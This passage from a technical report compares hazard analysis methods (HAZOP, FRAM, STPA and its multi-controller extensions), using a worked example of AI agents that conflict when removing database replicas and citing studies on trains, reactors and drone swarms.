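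The team then works out the consequences of each deviation. If an accident is possible, the team looks for causes, lists the existing safeguards and decides whether they are adequate. It records these findings and recommends changes to the design or to working practices.

In the replica example, the flows are the readings that agents receive and the commands they send:

| Flow | Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
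|---|---|---|---|
| Replica count to the cost agent | No | The agent receives no count | It acts on an older count that is still in its context |
| Replica count to the cost agent | Late | The agent acts on a count that is 20 seconds old | The maintenance agent has removed a replica since, so *n* falls to 1 |
| Load reading to the scaling agent | Part of | The agent learns the load but not why a replica is out | It restores a replica that is under repair |
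| All removal commands to the pool | More | Two removals arrive close together | *n* falls to 1 |

The team can find the double removal with either guide word, "late" or "more", without assuming that something has failed. "Late" also prompts the team to check the age of the reading, a step a fault tree analyst might skip.

However, the result depends on how the team divides the system. If it examines each agent's commands separately, "more" means that the cost agent removes two replicas, which its rule forbids. The team finds the conflict only if it applies the word to the combined removal commands from all agents that reach the pool. Teikari advises defining the boundaries of the analysis clearly so that the team does not overlook elements at interfaces. For agents, it is sensible to give each shared resource its own section of the analysis, which includes the commands from all its controllers.

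HAZOP can also examine a proposed remedy. Suppose the designers try to prevent double removals by having each agent message the other before it removes a replica. With "no", the message never arrives. With "late", it arrives after the other agent has acted. With "other than", the receiving agent mistakes the message for an instruction and removes a replica itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet misread o3's message about the mailing list in a similar way in the AI Village. A message in ordinary language can be misread in far more ways than a number can deviate, so the team could never list every misreading under "other than".

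Teikari describes how Korean engineers applied HAZOP to the software of a reactor protection system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions become dangerous. They replaced the guide words with phrases suited to software, such as "within range, but wrong" for a sensor value that looks plausible but is incorrect. That phrase would also fit an out-of-date count of three. The engineers had 20 such checks for each of 19 software modules, 380 in total. They then used fault trees to locate the exact errors in the areas where HAZOP had found weaknesses. Using HAZOP before fault trees could also work for agents, since a deviation such as "two removals arrive close together" gives the fault tree analyst a branch to develop.

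The reactor software always responds the same way to the same inputs in the same state, so an answer about its behavior holds until someone changes the code. A language-model agent that receives no replica count might wait on one run and remove a replica on the next. A HAZOP team can still identify the missing count as a danger, but it may need tests to learn how the agent responds.

Users value HAZOP because its guide words lead the team through deviations it might otherwise overlook. However, Teikari expects a study to take several weeks, and a team analysing agents would have to repeat part of the work whenever an agent gained a new tool.

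### Functional Resonance Analysis Method

FRAM begins with the adjustments that people make in everyday work, rather than with failures or deviations. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed it from the idea that these adjustments are the source of both success and failure. According to *Introduction to FRAM*, the method describes outcomes in terms of resonance. Each part of an activity varies a little, usually without harm, but the variations can coincide and reinforce one another.

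*First steps* (Hollnagel, 2017), a set of slides, sets out the FRAM procedure. The analyst states the purpose of the analysis, describes the activity as a set of functions, which are things that people or machines do, and records how each function varies on ordinary days and in extreme cases. The analyst then examines particular situations to see how variation in one function could affect others, and proposes ways to monitor or reduce that variation. The result is a map of the functions and their dependencies, along with the combinations that deserve attention.

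Six aspects describe each function. Fassam, in *The investigator's toolkit*, a guide from England's health safety investigators, names them as inputs, outputs, preconditions, controls, time and resources. For the cost agent's removal of a replica, they could be:

| Aspect | Meaning | Cost agent's removal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The hourly check of the pool |
| Output | What the function produces | A lower number of replicas serving |
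| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | Three replicas are serving |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Part of the cloud provider's limit on commands |
| Control | What guides the function | The rule for removing replicas |
| Time | When the function must happen | Before the count changes |

The maintenance agent's removal has the same output and precondition. The analyst connects each output to the aspects it affects, so a line runs from each agent's removal to the other's precondition. The diagram shows this dependency even though neither agent has failed and the two never exchange messages.

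The analyst then considers how the timing varies. Suppose each agent usually takes 20 seconds to act on a reading, but sometimes takes 90 because the cloud provider is busy and responds slowly. The share of hours with a collision then rises from about 1.1% to 4.9%. If the provider is busy because of heavy traffic from the company's own users, the database is also under heavy load, and the one remaining replica is more likely to be overwhelmed. Slow responses, two checks close together and heavy traffic are all ordinary events. An analyst using FRAM considers them together, whereas a basic fault tree treats each event only as happening or not.

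FRAM leaves much to the analyst's judgement. Hollnagel says the method makes no assumptions about how a system is organised, and *How to Build a FRAM Model* explains that the analyst has to build the model before analysing it. An analyst who leaves out the nightly reporting agent will not discover that its queries can trigger the scaling agent. The analyst also has to choose which situations to examine, and seven functions that can each be on time or late give 128 combinations. FRAM software shows whether a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still lack an important function.

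FRAM also has no general threshold at which combined variation becomes a hazard. The collision rates above come from a separate calculation, and the diagram alone would show only that a collision is possible. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) advises against using the method without knowing its theory and says that analysts also need practical experience.

Supporters of FRAM argue that some accidents are better explained by coincidence than by a chain of causes. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *An application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to risk assessment* (2013) makes this argument and uses FRAM to assess the risks of organisational change, where there may be no faulty component to find. *Teaming with industrial cobots* (Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues, 2021) applies FRAM and two other methods to an industrial robot that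 works alongside people. It concludes that such methods can reveal results of joint actions that an analyst may miss by examining each agent's failures separately. The study used a single case to test whether the methods were feasible for such robots, and did not measure how many hazards each method finds. Experiments comparing older methods with STPA address that question more directly.

FRAM suits language-model agents because it accounts for everyday variation, and their behaviour also changes from run to run. Researchers applied it to a coding agent in 2026. Analysts of human work can ask people how they adjust when short of time, but for agents they would need logs or repeated trials to learn how much delays and decisions normally vary.

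## System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

An analyst using STPA goes through the commands in a design and works out when each would be dangerous. The method is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's account of how accidents happen. In STAMP, accidents result from a failure to enforce constraints on a system's behaviour, and a broken part is only one possible cause of that failure.

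STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and builds loss scenarios that explain how those actions could occur. Analysts often return to an earlier step when they find something new in a later one.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

The replica example already has one loss, L-1 (users lose access to the data), and one hazard, H-1 (fewer than two replicas serving). The first step also produces constraints on the system. Leveson and Thomas derive some constraints by inverting a hazard, and others by working out what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway:

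- **SC-1:** The database must have at least two replicas serving at all times. [H-1]
- **SC-2:** If fewer than two replicas are serving, the system must detect this and restore one before users lose access. [H-1]

Neither line names a mechanism. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution this early because designers may then overlook better ones.

### Control structure

A human operator supervises the three agents and can also act on the replicas directly. In the diagram, the operator is at the top, the agents are side by side in the middle, and the pool of replicas is at the bottom. The paths are:

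| Controller | Acts on | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Cost agent | Change its rule, pause it, resume it | Log of the agent's commands |
| Operator | Maintenance agent | Change its rule, pause it, resume it | Log of the agent's commands |
| Operator | Scaling agent | Change its rule, pause it, resume it | Log of the agent's commands |
| Operator | Replica pool | Take a replica out, restore a replica | Number serving and load, on a dashboard |
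| Cost agent | Replica pool | Take one replica out | Number serving |
| Maintenance agent | Replica pool | Take one replica out | Number serving |
| Scaling agent | Replica pool | Restore replicas | Load |

No path connects one agent to another. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as several controllers that can send conflicting commands to one component with no way to detect the conflict. The cost and maintenance agents have this flaw.

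The analyst then divides the constraints among the controllers as responsibilities and works out what information each controller needs to fulfill them. To satisfy SC-2, some controller has to restore a replica when the count falls below two. The scaling agent can restore replicas but receives only the load, and the operator, who receives the count, may not be watching the dashboard at night. The analyst has therefore found, before considering any particular command, that one replica can serve alone until morning.

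Analysts usually start with a coarse diagram and add detail later. Leveson and Thomas draw two or three pilots as a single flight crew. The same shortcut is risky with AI agents, because drawing all three as one box labelled "automation" would hide any conflict between them. Control structures also tend to leave out purely physical effects, so the analyst would have to add the nightly reporting agent's effect on the load as a separate input.

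### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas write each one in five parts:

| Source | Type | Command | Context | Linked hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost agent | gives | the command to remove a replica | when only two are serving | H-1 |

The context is essential because the same command is acceptable when three replicas are serving. The type describes how the command goes wrong, and there are four:

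- the controller does not give the command when it is needed;
- the controller gives the command when it is dangerous;
- the controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops a continuous command too soon or applies it too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". That claim covers the types, not the contexts, which the analyst still has to find. For "remove a replica", the table might look like this:

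| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | **UCA-1:** The maintenance agent does not remove a replica when that replica holds wrong data. [H-2] |
| Given | **UCA-2:** The cost agent removes a replica when two or fewer are serving. [H-1] |
| Given | **UCA-3:** The cost agent removes a replica when three are serving and another agent is already removing one. [H-1] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | **UCA-4:** The cost agent removes a replica too early, before one that has just rejoined can answer users. [H-1] |
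| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable |

UCA-2, UCA-3 and UCA-4 also apply to the maintenance agent. The last row is empty because a removal is a single command with no duration. If a replica stays out too long, the problem belongs in the table for "restore a replica", because the restore command came late or not at all.

UCA-1 has no connection with H-1, since leaving a replica in service cannot reduce the count. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe action without a hazard as a sign that the list of hazards may be incomplete. The analyst therefore returns to the first step and adds two lines:

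- **L-2:** Users receive wrong data.
- **H-2:** The database has a replica in service that holds wrong data. [L-2]

H-2 also covers the case in which the scaling agent restores a replica while the maintenance agent is still repairing it.

UCA-2 and UCA-3 differ in timing. In the original double removal, the second agent acted five seconds after the first, when only two replicas were serving, so the second removal was an instance of UCA-2. But a replica may need time to finish its current requests before it leaves. If the first replica took 15 seconds, three replicas would still be serving when the second agent acted. UCA-2 would not apply, and reading the count again just before acting would not help, because the count of three would be correct. UCA-3 covers these overlapping removals.

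The context has to describe the true state of the system. "When the cost agent wrongly takes the count to be three" is a possible cause of UCA-2, so it belongs in the fourth step. Analysts keep an unsafe control action in the table even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. For example, UCA-2 stays even if the cloud provider normally refuses to shut down a busy machine.

The same analysis applies to the operator's commands. One entry might be "The operator pauses the scaling agent when fewer than two replicas are serving". It links to H-1 because the pause could delay the return of a second replica.

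### Context tables

The controllers and commands are already in the diagram, so the difficult part of the third step is finding the contexts. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, argued that analysts had been doing this ad hoc and could easily miss some. He breaks each context into variables and values. "When two replicas are serving", for instance, becomes the variable "replicas serving" with the value "two". The analyst lists the variables that affect whether the command is safe, then decides for every combination of their values whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be.

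This also makes vague entries more precise. One of Thomas's examples is a robotic arm on a space station that captures a vehicle "too early". Replacing "too early" with "while the vehicle's thrusters are on" specifies what an engineer has to prevent.

The following table covers the maintenance agent's command to remove replica B:

| Replicas serving | Another removal under way | B holds wrong data | Hazard if the agent removes B | Hazard if it does not |
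|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | No | No | None | None |
| Three | No | Yes | None | H-2 |
| Three | Yes | No | H-1 | None |
| Three | Yes | Yes | H-1 | H-2 |
| Two | No | No | H-1 | None |
| Two | No | Yes | H-1 | H-2 |
| Two | Yes | No | H-1 | None |
| Two | Yes | Yes | H-1 | H-2 |

In three of the eight rows, the agent causes a hazard whether or not it removes B. The safety requirements conflict in those rows because one forbids the removal and the other requires it. Let G(*c*) mean that giving the command in context *c* leads to a hazard, and let W(*c*) mean that withholding it does. A program can find the conflicts by searching for contexts where both G(*c*) and W(*c*) are true.

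Thomas finds a conflict of this kind in a controller for train doors. In an emergency on a moving train, opening the doors could injure passengers and keeping them closed could trap them. The controller has no choice that avoids both dangers, so Thomas suggests changing the rest of the design so that passengers can escape into the next carriage and the brakes stop the train. For the replicas, the designers could have the scaling agent restore another replica before the maintenance agent removes B.

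Safety requirements can also conflict with a system's goals, and the thesis includes a method for detecting these conflicts automatically. The cost agent's task is to save money by removing a replica whenever it sees three serving. A safety requirement derived from UCA-3 forbids the removal if another is under way. The task and the requirement conflict when three replicas are serving and another agent has started a removal. A program could find this conflict from the written requirements, without running either agent, as long as the table has a variable for whether another removal is under way.

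Each command needs its own table, and the number of rows is the product of the number of values each variable can take. With *k* two-valued variables, there are 2ᵏ rows, or 8 for three variables and 1,024 for ten. The table grows quickly when it includes other agents. Suppose it has two two-valued variables, plus one variable for each other agent, which can be idle, preparing to act or acting. With nine other agents, the table has 4 × 3⁹ = 78,732 rows.

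Thomas concedes that this "brute-force" procedure can take a long time and proposes ways to shorten it. Merging rows where a variable makes no difference reduces his train-door table from eight rows to five. Analysts can also use rules to fill in large tables, and the replica table needs only two rules. Removing B is hazardous if two replicas are serving or another removal is under way, and leaving B in place is hazardous if it holds wrong data.

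Thomas also applied the procedure to a nuclear power plant, where a valve on the main steam line can isolate a steam generator. Four yes-or-no variables describe whether a tube has ruptured, whether each of two pipes is leaking, and whether the backup cooling is adequate. Closing the valve is hazardous in nine of the 16 combinations. If nothing is leaking, closing it shuts down the reactor needlessly. Closing it can also overheat the reactor if the backup cooling is inadequate, and it may then be better to leave the valve open even though some radioactive steam escapes into the rest of the system.

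The tables depend on the analyst's choice of variables, so Thomas acknowledges that the procedure is not infallible. He suggests deriving the variables from the hazards and then dividing them into more detailed ones. For aircraft that must stay a minimum distance apart, he starts with the current, required and future separation, then breaks future separation down into each aircraft's position, trajectory and flight plan. The same approach applied to H-1 would give the current, required and future numbers of replicas serving. The future number depends on removals already under way, so considering it could lead the analyst to the variable behind UCA-3.

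### Loss scenarios for the overlapping removal

A loss scenario explains how a hazard could come about. Some scenarios explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. Others begin with a safe command that goes wrong on its way to the controlled process or has the wrong effect when it arrives. UCA-3, in which the cost agent removes a replica while another agent is already removing one, could arise in several ways:

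- **Stale feedback.** The cost agent reads a count of three when no other removal is under way. While its language model is producing the next tool call, the maintenance agent starts a removal. The cost agent then acts on the old reading.
- **Wrong process model.** Suppose the designers add a notice that tells each agent about removals under way. The cost agent receives the notice, but its context still contains an earlier message saying that the maintenance agent has finished for the night. The model relies on the earlier message and removes a replica.
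- **Late command.** The cost agent sends its command when no other removal is under way. The cloud provider is busy and holds the command in a queue for a minute. By the time the pool carries it out, the maintenance agent has started a removal.

Strictly, the late command is not an instance of UCA-3, because the cost agent's decision was safe at the time. The result is the same, however, and a better model or prompt for that agent would not prevent it.

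Each scenario connects several events. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing separate factors, such as "count out of date" and "slow provider". Such a list reduces the step to something like an FMEA and can hide how the events combine.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, found a similar problem with stale feedback in software that changes its own settings while running. In their water-heater example, one part of the software monitors the flow of water and another uses that information to choose new settings. If the monitor is late in recording a change, the software may choose settings for the old flow and overheat the water. They also applied STPA to a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle:

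| System | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Wireless sensor network | 2 | 29 | 33 |
| Underwater vehicle | 3 | 45 | 60 |

The number of possible scenarios grows combinatorially, so Diemert and Weber recorded only one or two for each unsafe control action. Their totals therefore don't measure how many ways the systems could fail. They also did not test whether other analysts would produce the same results.

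### From scenarios to a design constraint

Inverting UCA-3 gives the constraint that the cost agent must not remove a replica while another agent is removing one. The cost agent cannot reliably satisfy this constraint in the current design. According to Thomas's thesis, a controller needs information on at least the variables in its hazardous contexts, but the cost agent receives only the number of replicas serving.

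Adding the missing feedback would help but would not be enough. The information could still go out of date, the model could misinterpret it, and the provider could still delay the command. A constraint on the pool addresses all three scenarios:

- **DC-1:** The pool must accept a removal only if at least two replicas will remain in service after all removals already under way have finished. [UCA-2, UCA-3]

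Let *r* be the number of removals that the pool has accepted but not finished. The pool accepts another only if

*n* − *r* ≥ 3

With three replicas serving and no removal under way, 3 − 0 = 3, so the pool accepts the first request. When the second arrives, 3 − 1 = 2, so the pool refuses it. The pool must check the condition and increase *r* in a single step, or two requests could both pass before either is recorded. It must also run the check after any queue, or a delayed command could pass too early.

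DC-1 does not specify an enforcement mechanism. A small program in front of the pool could enforce it, or the agents could reserve the pool before reading the count. A reservation would have to last until the removal was complete. If it expired while the command was still in the provider's queue, the late-command scenario would still be possible.

The nuclear plant in Thomas's thesis has a comparable arrangement. A human operator and three automated systems can each order the steam valve to close, and a module selects which commands to forward according to fixed priorities. Such a module also needs analysis. Leveson and Thomas list a wrong priority scheme as a possible cause of a hazard, and a program that guarded the replicas could wrongly block the removal of one that held bad data.

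### Thomas's top-down procedure for scenarios

The fourth step originally gave analysts a list of possible causes and left them to work backwards from each unsafe control action. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more structured procedure, partly because new analysts tended to get stuck. It starts with four broad classes of scenario, each with a fixed form of words. For UCA-3, they are:

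| Class | General form | Replica example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The feedback correctly shows the context, but the controller gives the command | The cost agent receives notice of another removal and removes a replica anyway |
| Unsafe feedback | The context is true, but the feedback does not adequately show it | Another removal is under way, but the cost agent sees only a count of three |
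| Unsafe control path | The controller does not give the command in that context, but the controlled process receives it | The provider's queue releases an old removal command during another removal |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The controlled process does not receive the command but behaves as if it had | A replica crashes during another agent's removal |

Adding the crash is useful because DC-1 would not prevent it. The pool may correctly accept a removal while three replicas are serving, then lose another to a hardware fault before the removal is complete, which would leave only one. The designers would need a way to cancel the removal or to restore a replica quickly enough to satisfy SC-2.

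After writing the broad scenarios, the analyst looks for solutions before investigating detailed causes. For the unsafe-feedback scenario, designers could add a notice that removals are under way without first working out every reason it was missing. The analyst then refines the scenarios, considering causes with and without a component failure, and looks for further solutions. This can continue as the design develops.

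Thomas demonstrates the procedure on the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. For the unsafe-feedback scenario, the analyst assumes that the landing sensors have not failed and asks the engineers what could trigger them in flight. One answer is the deployment of the legs. The scenario for unsafe controller behaviour leads to a requirement that the software not shut down the engines without a current indication of landing. According to Thomas, the real software lacked this requirement. The example explains the reasoning well, but Thomas already knew the cause of the crash, so it doesn't show that an analyst would have found it beforehand.

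Thomas lists 14 applications of the procedure between 2016 and 2024, in fields including nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and online software. He says every application identified critical scenarios or causes that people had overlooked. These findings included catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had passed certification but were not yet in operation, and flaws in online services that would have caused large outages about a week later.

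Thomas (2024), in the companion slides *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, describes this as eight years of testing. The drawbacks Thomas lists are that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. The listed benefits include less repetition and less dependence on who does the analysis.

These results are encouraging but hard to assess. They come from the procedure's developer, who doesn't say how many scenarios were found or compare the results with those of analysts who spent the same time using the older approach. A second look at a system might reveal something new whatever procedure the analyst followed. Separate studies compare STPA with other hazard analysis methods.

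None of the 14 titles mentions agents built on language models, and one part of the procedure may be harder to apply to them. To refine a scenario, the analyst asks experts on the system why a controller would make a particular decision. In one project, the experts answered in less than 15 minutes. Engineers may find the question much harder to answer for a language-model agent, because they have no written control algorithm to consult.

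### When the other controller is missing from the context

In basic STPA, the analyst examines one command at a time. The two removals are hazardous only together, so the analyst has to include one agent's action in the context for the other's command. UCA-3 does this, but the conflict was already known from the example. Without the column for another removal, the context table would have four rows, and both rows with three replicas serving would list the removal as safe.

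The fourth step gives the analyst another chance to find conflicts between agents. Leveson and Thomas's list of causes includes conflicting commands from other controllers and wrong assumptions about what those controllers are doing. An analyst who had recorded only UCA-2 could ask why an agent would remove a replica when two are serving, and discover that another agent had changed the count since the last reading. This would reveal the original double removal, but might not reveal the overlapping version, in which the count of three is still correct when both agents give their commands.

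The loop between the cost agent and the scaling agent is even easier to miss. An analyst could record it as "The cost agent removes a replica when the load is above 160 requests per second" and link it to a new hazard for replicas that repeatedly leave and rejoin. The figure of 160 is twice the scaling agent's threshold of 80 requests per machine. Neither the cost agent's rule nor its feedback includes load, so an analyst who studied only the cost agent would have no reason to write that context down.

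## Extensions of STPA for several controllers

Matthew Placke (2014), Kip Johnson (2017) and Andrew Kopeikin (2024), all graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed procedures that prompt the analyst to look for conflicts between controllers that basic STPA can miss. Leveson supervised all three, and Thomas co-supervised Placke. Much of the evidence for the extensions therefore comes from one research group.

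### Placke's comparison of control systems

A car may contain several control systems whose developers never coordinated. Each system can pass its own safety analysis and still conflict with the others when they all act on the same brakes and engine. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (Placke, 2014) presents a way to look for these conflicts from the concept stage onwards.

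If engineers have already applied STPA to each system, the analyst uses the resulting tables of unsafe control actions to find potential conflicts between controllers. According to *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA* (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015), the method can scale to systems with many controllers because the analyst does not have to list or examine every possible scenario.

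For the replica pool, a comparison in this spirit could ask whether one agent's command creates the context in which another agent's command is unsafe:

| Command | State it leaves behind | Command that is unsafe in that state |
|---|---|---|
| The cost agent removes a replica | Two replicas are serving | The maintenance agent removes another [H-1] |
| The maintenance agent removes a replica for repair | The replica may hold wrong data | The scaling agent restores it [H-2] |
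| The scaling agent restores a sound replica | Three replicas are serving | None, though the cost agent may now remove one again |

The first row is the original double removal. It follows from UCA-2 (an agent removes a replica when two or fewer are serving), which the analyst can write while studying either agent alone. With one command each, three agents need six such checks. Ten agents need 90, far fewer than their 1,024 joint combinations of commands.

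However, the comparison depends on what the separate tables contain. If they include UCA-2 but not UCA-3 (an agent removes a replica while another removal is under way), the analyst may miss overlapping removals. Comparing two agents at a time also misses conflicts that arise only when three act together, such as exceeding the cloud provider's limit on commands.

In a 2015 paper, Placke applied a method he had devised to three driver-assistance systems: advanced brake controls, advanced engine control and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. He identified conflicts that, in his judgement, would have prevented the systems from working successfully on the road. He predicted these conflicts from the design and did not observe them in a car. Engineers could check such predictions on a test track.

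The approach would suit a company that buys its cost agent from one supplier and its maintenance agent from another. Each supplier could provide a table for its own agent, and the company could compare the tables before connecting both agents to the pool.

### Johnson's STPA-Coordination

An analyst who finds that two commands clash still has to explain why the controllers failed to coordinate. Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, studied groups of people, organisations or machines ("decision units") whose decisions depend on one another. Safety in such a group depends partly on coordination, and Johnson argued that existing methods gave analysts little guidance for examining it.

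STPA-Coordination adds steps to STPA in which the analyst works out how coordination could lead to unsafe commands. Johnson supplies four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination as guidance. The elements include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. An analyst could put these four to the cost and maintenance agents as questions:

| Element | Question about the two removals | Answer | Possible remedy |
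|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can either agent overrule the other? | No | Give maintenance priority over saving money |
| Communication | Does either agent tell the other what it is doing? | No | Add a notice of removals under way |
| Predictability | Can either agent tell when the other will act? | No, since both check at random moments | Give each agent its own time slot |
| Common understanding | Do both agents know that they rely on the same spare replica? | No | Have both reserve the spare before using it |

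The time slots would be easy to implement. If the cost agent could act only on the hour and the maintenance agent only on the half-hour, the second agent to act would normally find two replicas serving and leave them alone. An analyst who recorded only that the agents' commands conflict might not consider this remedy.

Johnson tested STPA-Coordination on plans to bring uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and compared the results with an official functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when a system's functions fail. STPA-Coordination gave further insights into hazardous coordination scenarios and led to further recommendations. However, Johnson both developed the method and made the comparison, and may have been looking for gaps in the official analysis. Some of the new scenarios might also never occur in practice.

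The second case study used CAST-Coordination, the matching extension for accident investigation. Johnson applied it to a friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile during the Iraq war in 2003, and reports that it improved on the official investigations in identifying influences on the accident and recommending changes. Because the outcome was already known, the case study does not show that the method can identify hazards in advance.

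### Observed breakdowns in a Norwegian drone swarm

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues applied STPA-Coordination to people learning to operate Valkyrie, a drone swarm system at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, 2026). They build on *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025), which Johnson co-authored. They say that earlier applications, including some in air combat, showed that the method can model interactions between people and AI agents.

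The five-day Valkyrie course has a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. A mission operator assigns tasks and watches the scene, while a vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries. Trainees alternate between the two roles and manage up to three drones, which avoid collisions and land by themselves. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings.

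They report on two sessions held on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud. The operators complied with the training syllabus and operational guidelines in both sessions. The course nevertheless produced several coordination problems:

- **Authority:** Operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, especially when they were switching roles. This delayed tasks.
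- **Communication:** Alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes overwhelmed operators, who then missed other cues or responded late.
- **Predictability and common understanding:** The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably after a lost link or a low battery, but operators were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether they would continue a task.

Stensrud and colleagues identified breakdowns in all nine elements and found that a hazard often involved several at once. They also drew the team as a network in which each node is a function, such as launching a drone, and each link represents information, a command or a need to coordinate. This helps when people change roles, because the functions stay the same. Their proposed remedies included an interface that makes command authority clearer, training against opponents that change their behaviour, and stronger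 fallback software.

The analysts worked for the institute that ran the programme and already knew about the breakdowns that prompted the analysis. STPA-Coordination therefore did not predict these problems, which had been confirmed in real flights and simulator sessions. This undercuts the paper's conclusion that its results validate the method as a design-time tool. Stensrud and colleagues also write that the resulting constraints and training directly improved predictability and clarity of authority, but they give no before-and-after measurements. They call the method more complete than an ad hoc review, but they do not count the unsafe control actions or compare their findings with those of such a review.

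The study is better evidence that the nine elements help to organise known coordination problems than that they help to predict new ones. To test whether they help with prediction, one group could apply the method before a course begins, and another could compare the first group's list with the flight records after the course.

### Describing a team in STPA-Teaming

Besides exchanging messages, members of a human team establish roles, hand over authority and help one another complete tasks. Engineers have begun to design aircraft systems that work in similar ways. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin (2024) argues that these systems are hard to analyze with existing methods, and that this is partly why few are used in safety-critical fields. His extension of STPA, STPA-Teaming, gives analysts a vocabulary for describing the team and a procedure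 for finding unsafe combinations of commands.

The vocabulary comes from Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*. It begins with seven dimensions of the team's structure, shown here with values for the cost and maintenance agents:

| Dimension | Possible values | Cost and maintenance agents |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Human–human, human–machine, machine–machine | Machine–machine |
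| Hierarchical structure | Supervisory, peer, or a mix | Peer |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed motives, adversarial | Mixed, since one saves money and the other does repairs |
| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | Disconnected |
| Information exchange | Active (messages), passive (observation), none (prediction) | Passive, since each sees the count that the other changes |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Prescribed |
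| Developmental origins | Designed together, or meeting first in the field | Meeting in the field, if different suppliers built them |

The structure influences how the controllers interact. Kopeikin and colleagues define nine of these interactions, which they call collaborative control dynamics. They are separate from Johnson's nine elements, although the two lists overlap:

| Dynamic | Meaning | Example in the replica pool |
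|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers' models of the situation agree | The agents and the operator agree on which replica is under repair |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate directly, without a supervisor | The maintenance agent warns the cost agent before a removal |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies part of another's loop | The maintenance agent reports on a replica that the scaling agent has restored |
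| Shared authority | Several controllers may act on the same thing | Both agents may remove replicas |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands control to another | The operator takes over from the scaling agent |
| Dynamic authority | The division of authority changes during operation | Only the maintenance agent may remove replicas on weekends |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The order of supervision changes | The maintenance agent directs the others during a repair |
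| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | The company adds an agent that installs updates |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | The channel for warnings fails |

To see whether designers use such arrangements, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Some of the systems, such as drone light shows, were in service, while others were only concepts or prototypes. The researchers found every dynamic in at least some of the designs, and more dynamics per interaction in systems not yet in service. They caution that the sample does not represent all aerospace systems. In a NASA review, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) explain that most of the examples came up while the MIT team was reading about teaming, which would favour systems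 with elaborate interactions.

The analyst then adds these relationships to the control structure. Kopeikin and colleagues give each controller, in addition to its process model, models of its collaborators, of other controllers and of the environment, and channels for communicating with collaborators or observing them. A diagram of the cost agent in this form would show that it has a replica count but no information about the maintenance agent.

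### Finding unsafe combinations

In the third step, the analyst examines combinations of commands instead of single ones. For two controllers that can each give two commands, Kopeikin and colleagues list 16 combinations, from neither controller giving any command to both giving both. The analyst decides in what context each one would lead to a hazard. The cost and maintenance agents have one command each, so their table has four rows:

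| Cost agent | Maintenance agent | Context in which the combination is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Does not remove | Does not remove | A replica holds wrong data [H-2] |
| Does not remove | Removes one | Two or fewer replicas are serving [H-1] |
| Removes one | Does not remove | Two or fewer are serving [H-1], or one holds wrong data and the cost agent removes a different one [H-2] |
| Removes one | Removes one | Three or fewer are serving and the agents choose different replicas [H-1] |

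The last row contains the double removal. Listing the agents and their commands produces this row, so the analyst doesn't have to think of adding the other agent's removal to a context. The analyst could still dismiss the row by assuming that the second agent would see two replicas and stop, the same assumption that can hide the double removal in a fault tree. It is safer to decide first whether the combination would be dangerous, and to consider how it could occur later, in the step on causes.

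Another table covers timing. It lists which controller starts or ends a command first, with eight orderings for two controllers and two commands. Two of the orderings for the removals are:

- The maintenance agent starts its removal before the cost agent's removal ends.
- The maintenance agent starts its removal after the cost agent's removal ends.

If the system starts with three serving replicas and nobody restores one, both orderings leave a single replica. The first ordering is the overlapping case from UCA-3 and the second falls under UCA-2, so they need different remedies. The table compares events two at a time, so longer sequences, such as a removal followed by a repair and a restore, need a formal model such as a Petri net.

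The procedure also has the analyst consider four problems with authority that arise in teams. For the replica pool, they could take these forms:

- **Gap:** Nobody gives a command that the situation requires. After a double removal on a quiet night, no agent restores a replica.
- **Overlap:** Several controllers give a command that only one should give, as in the double removal.
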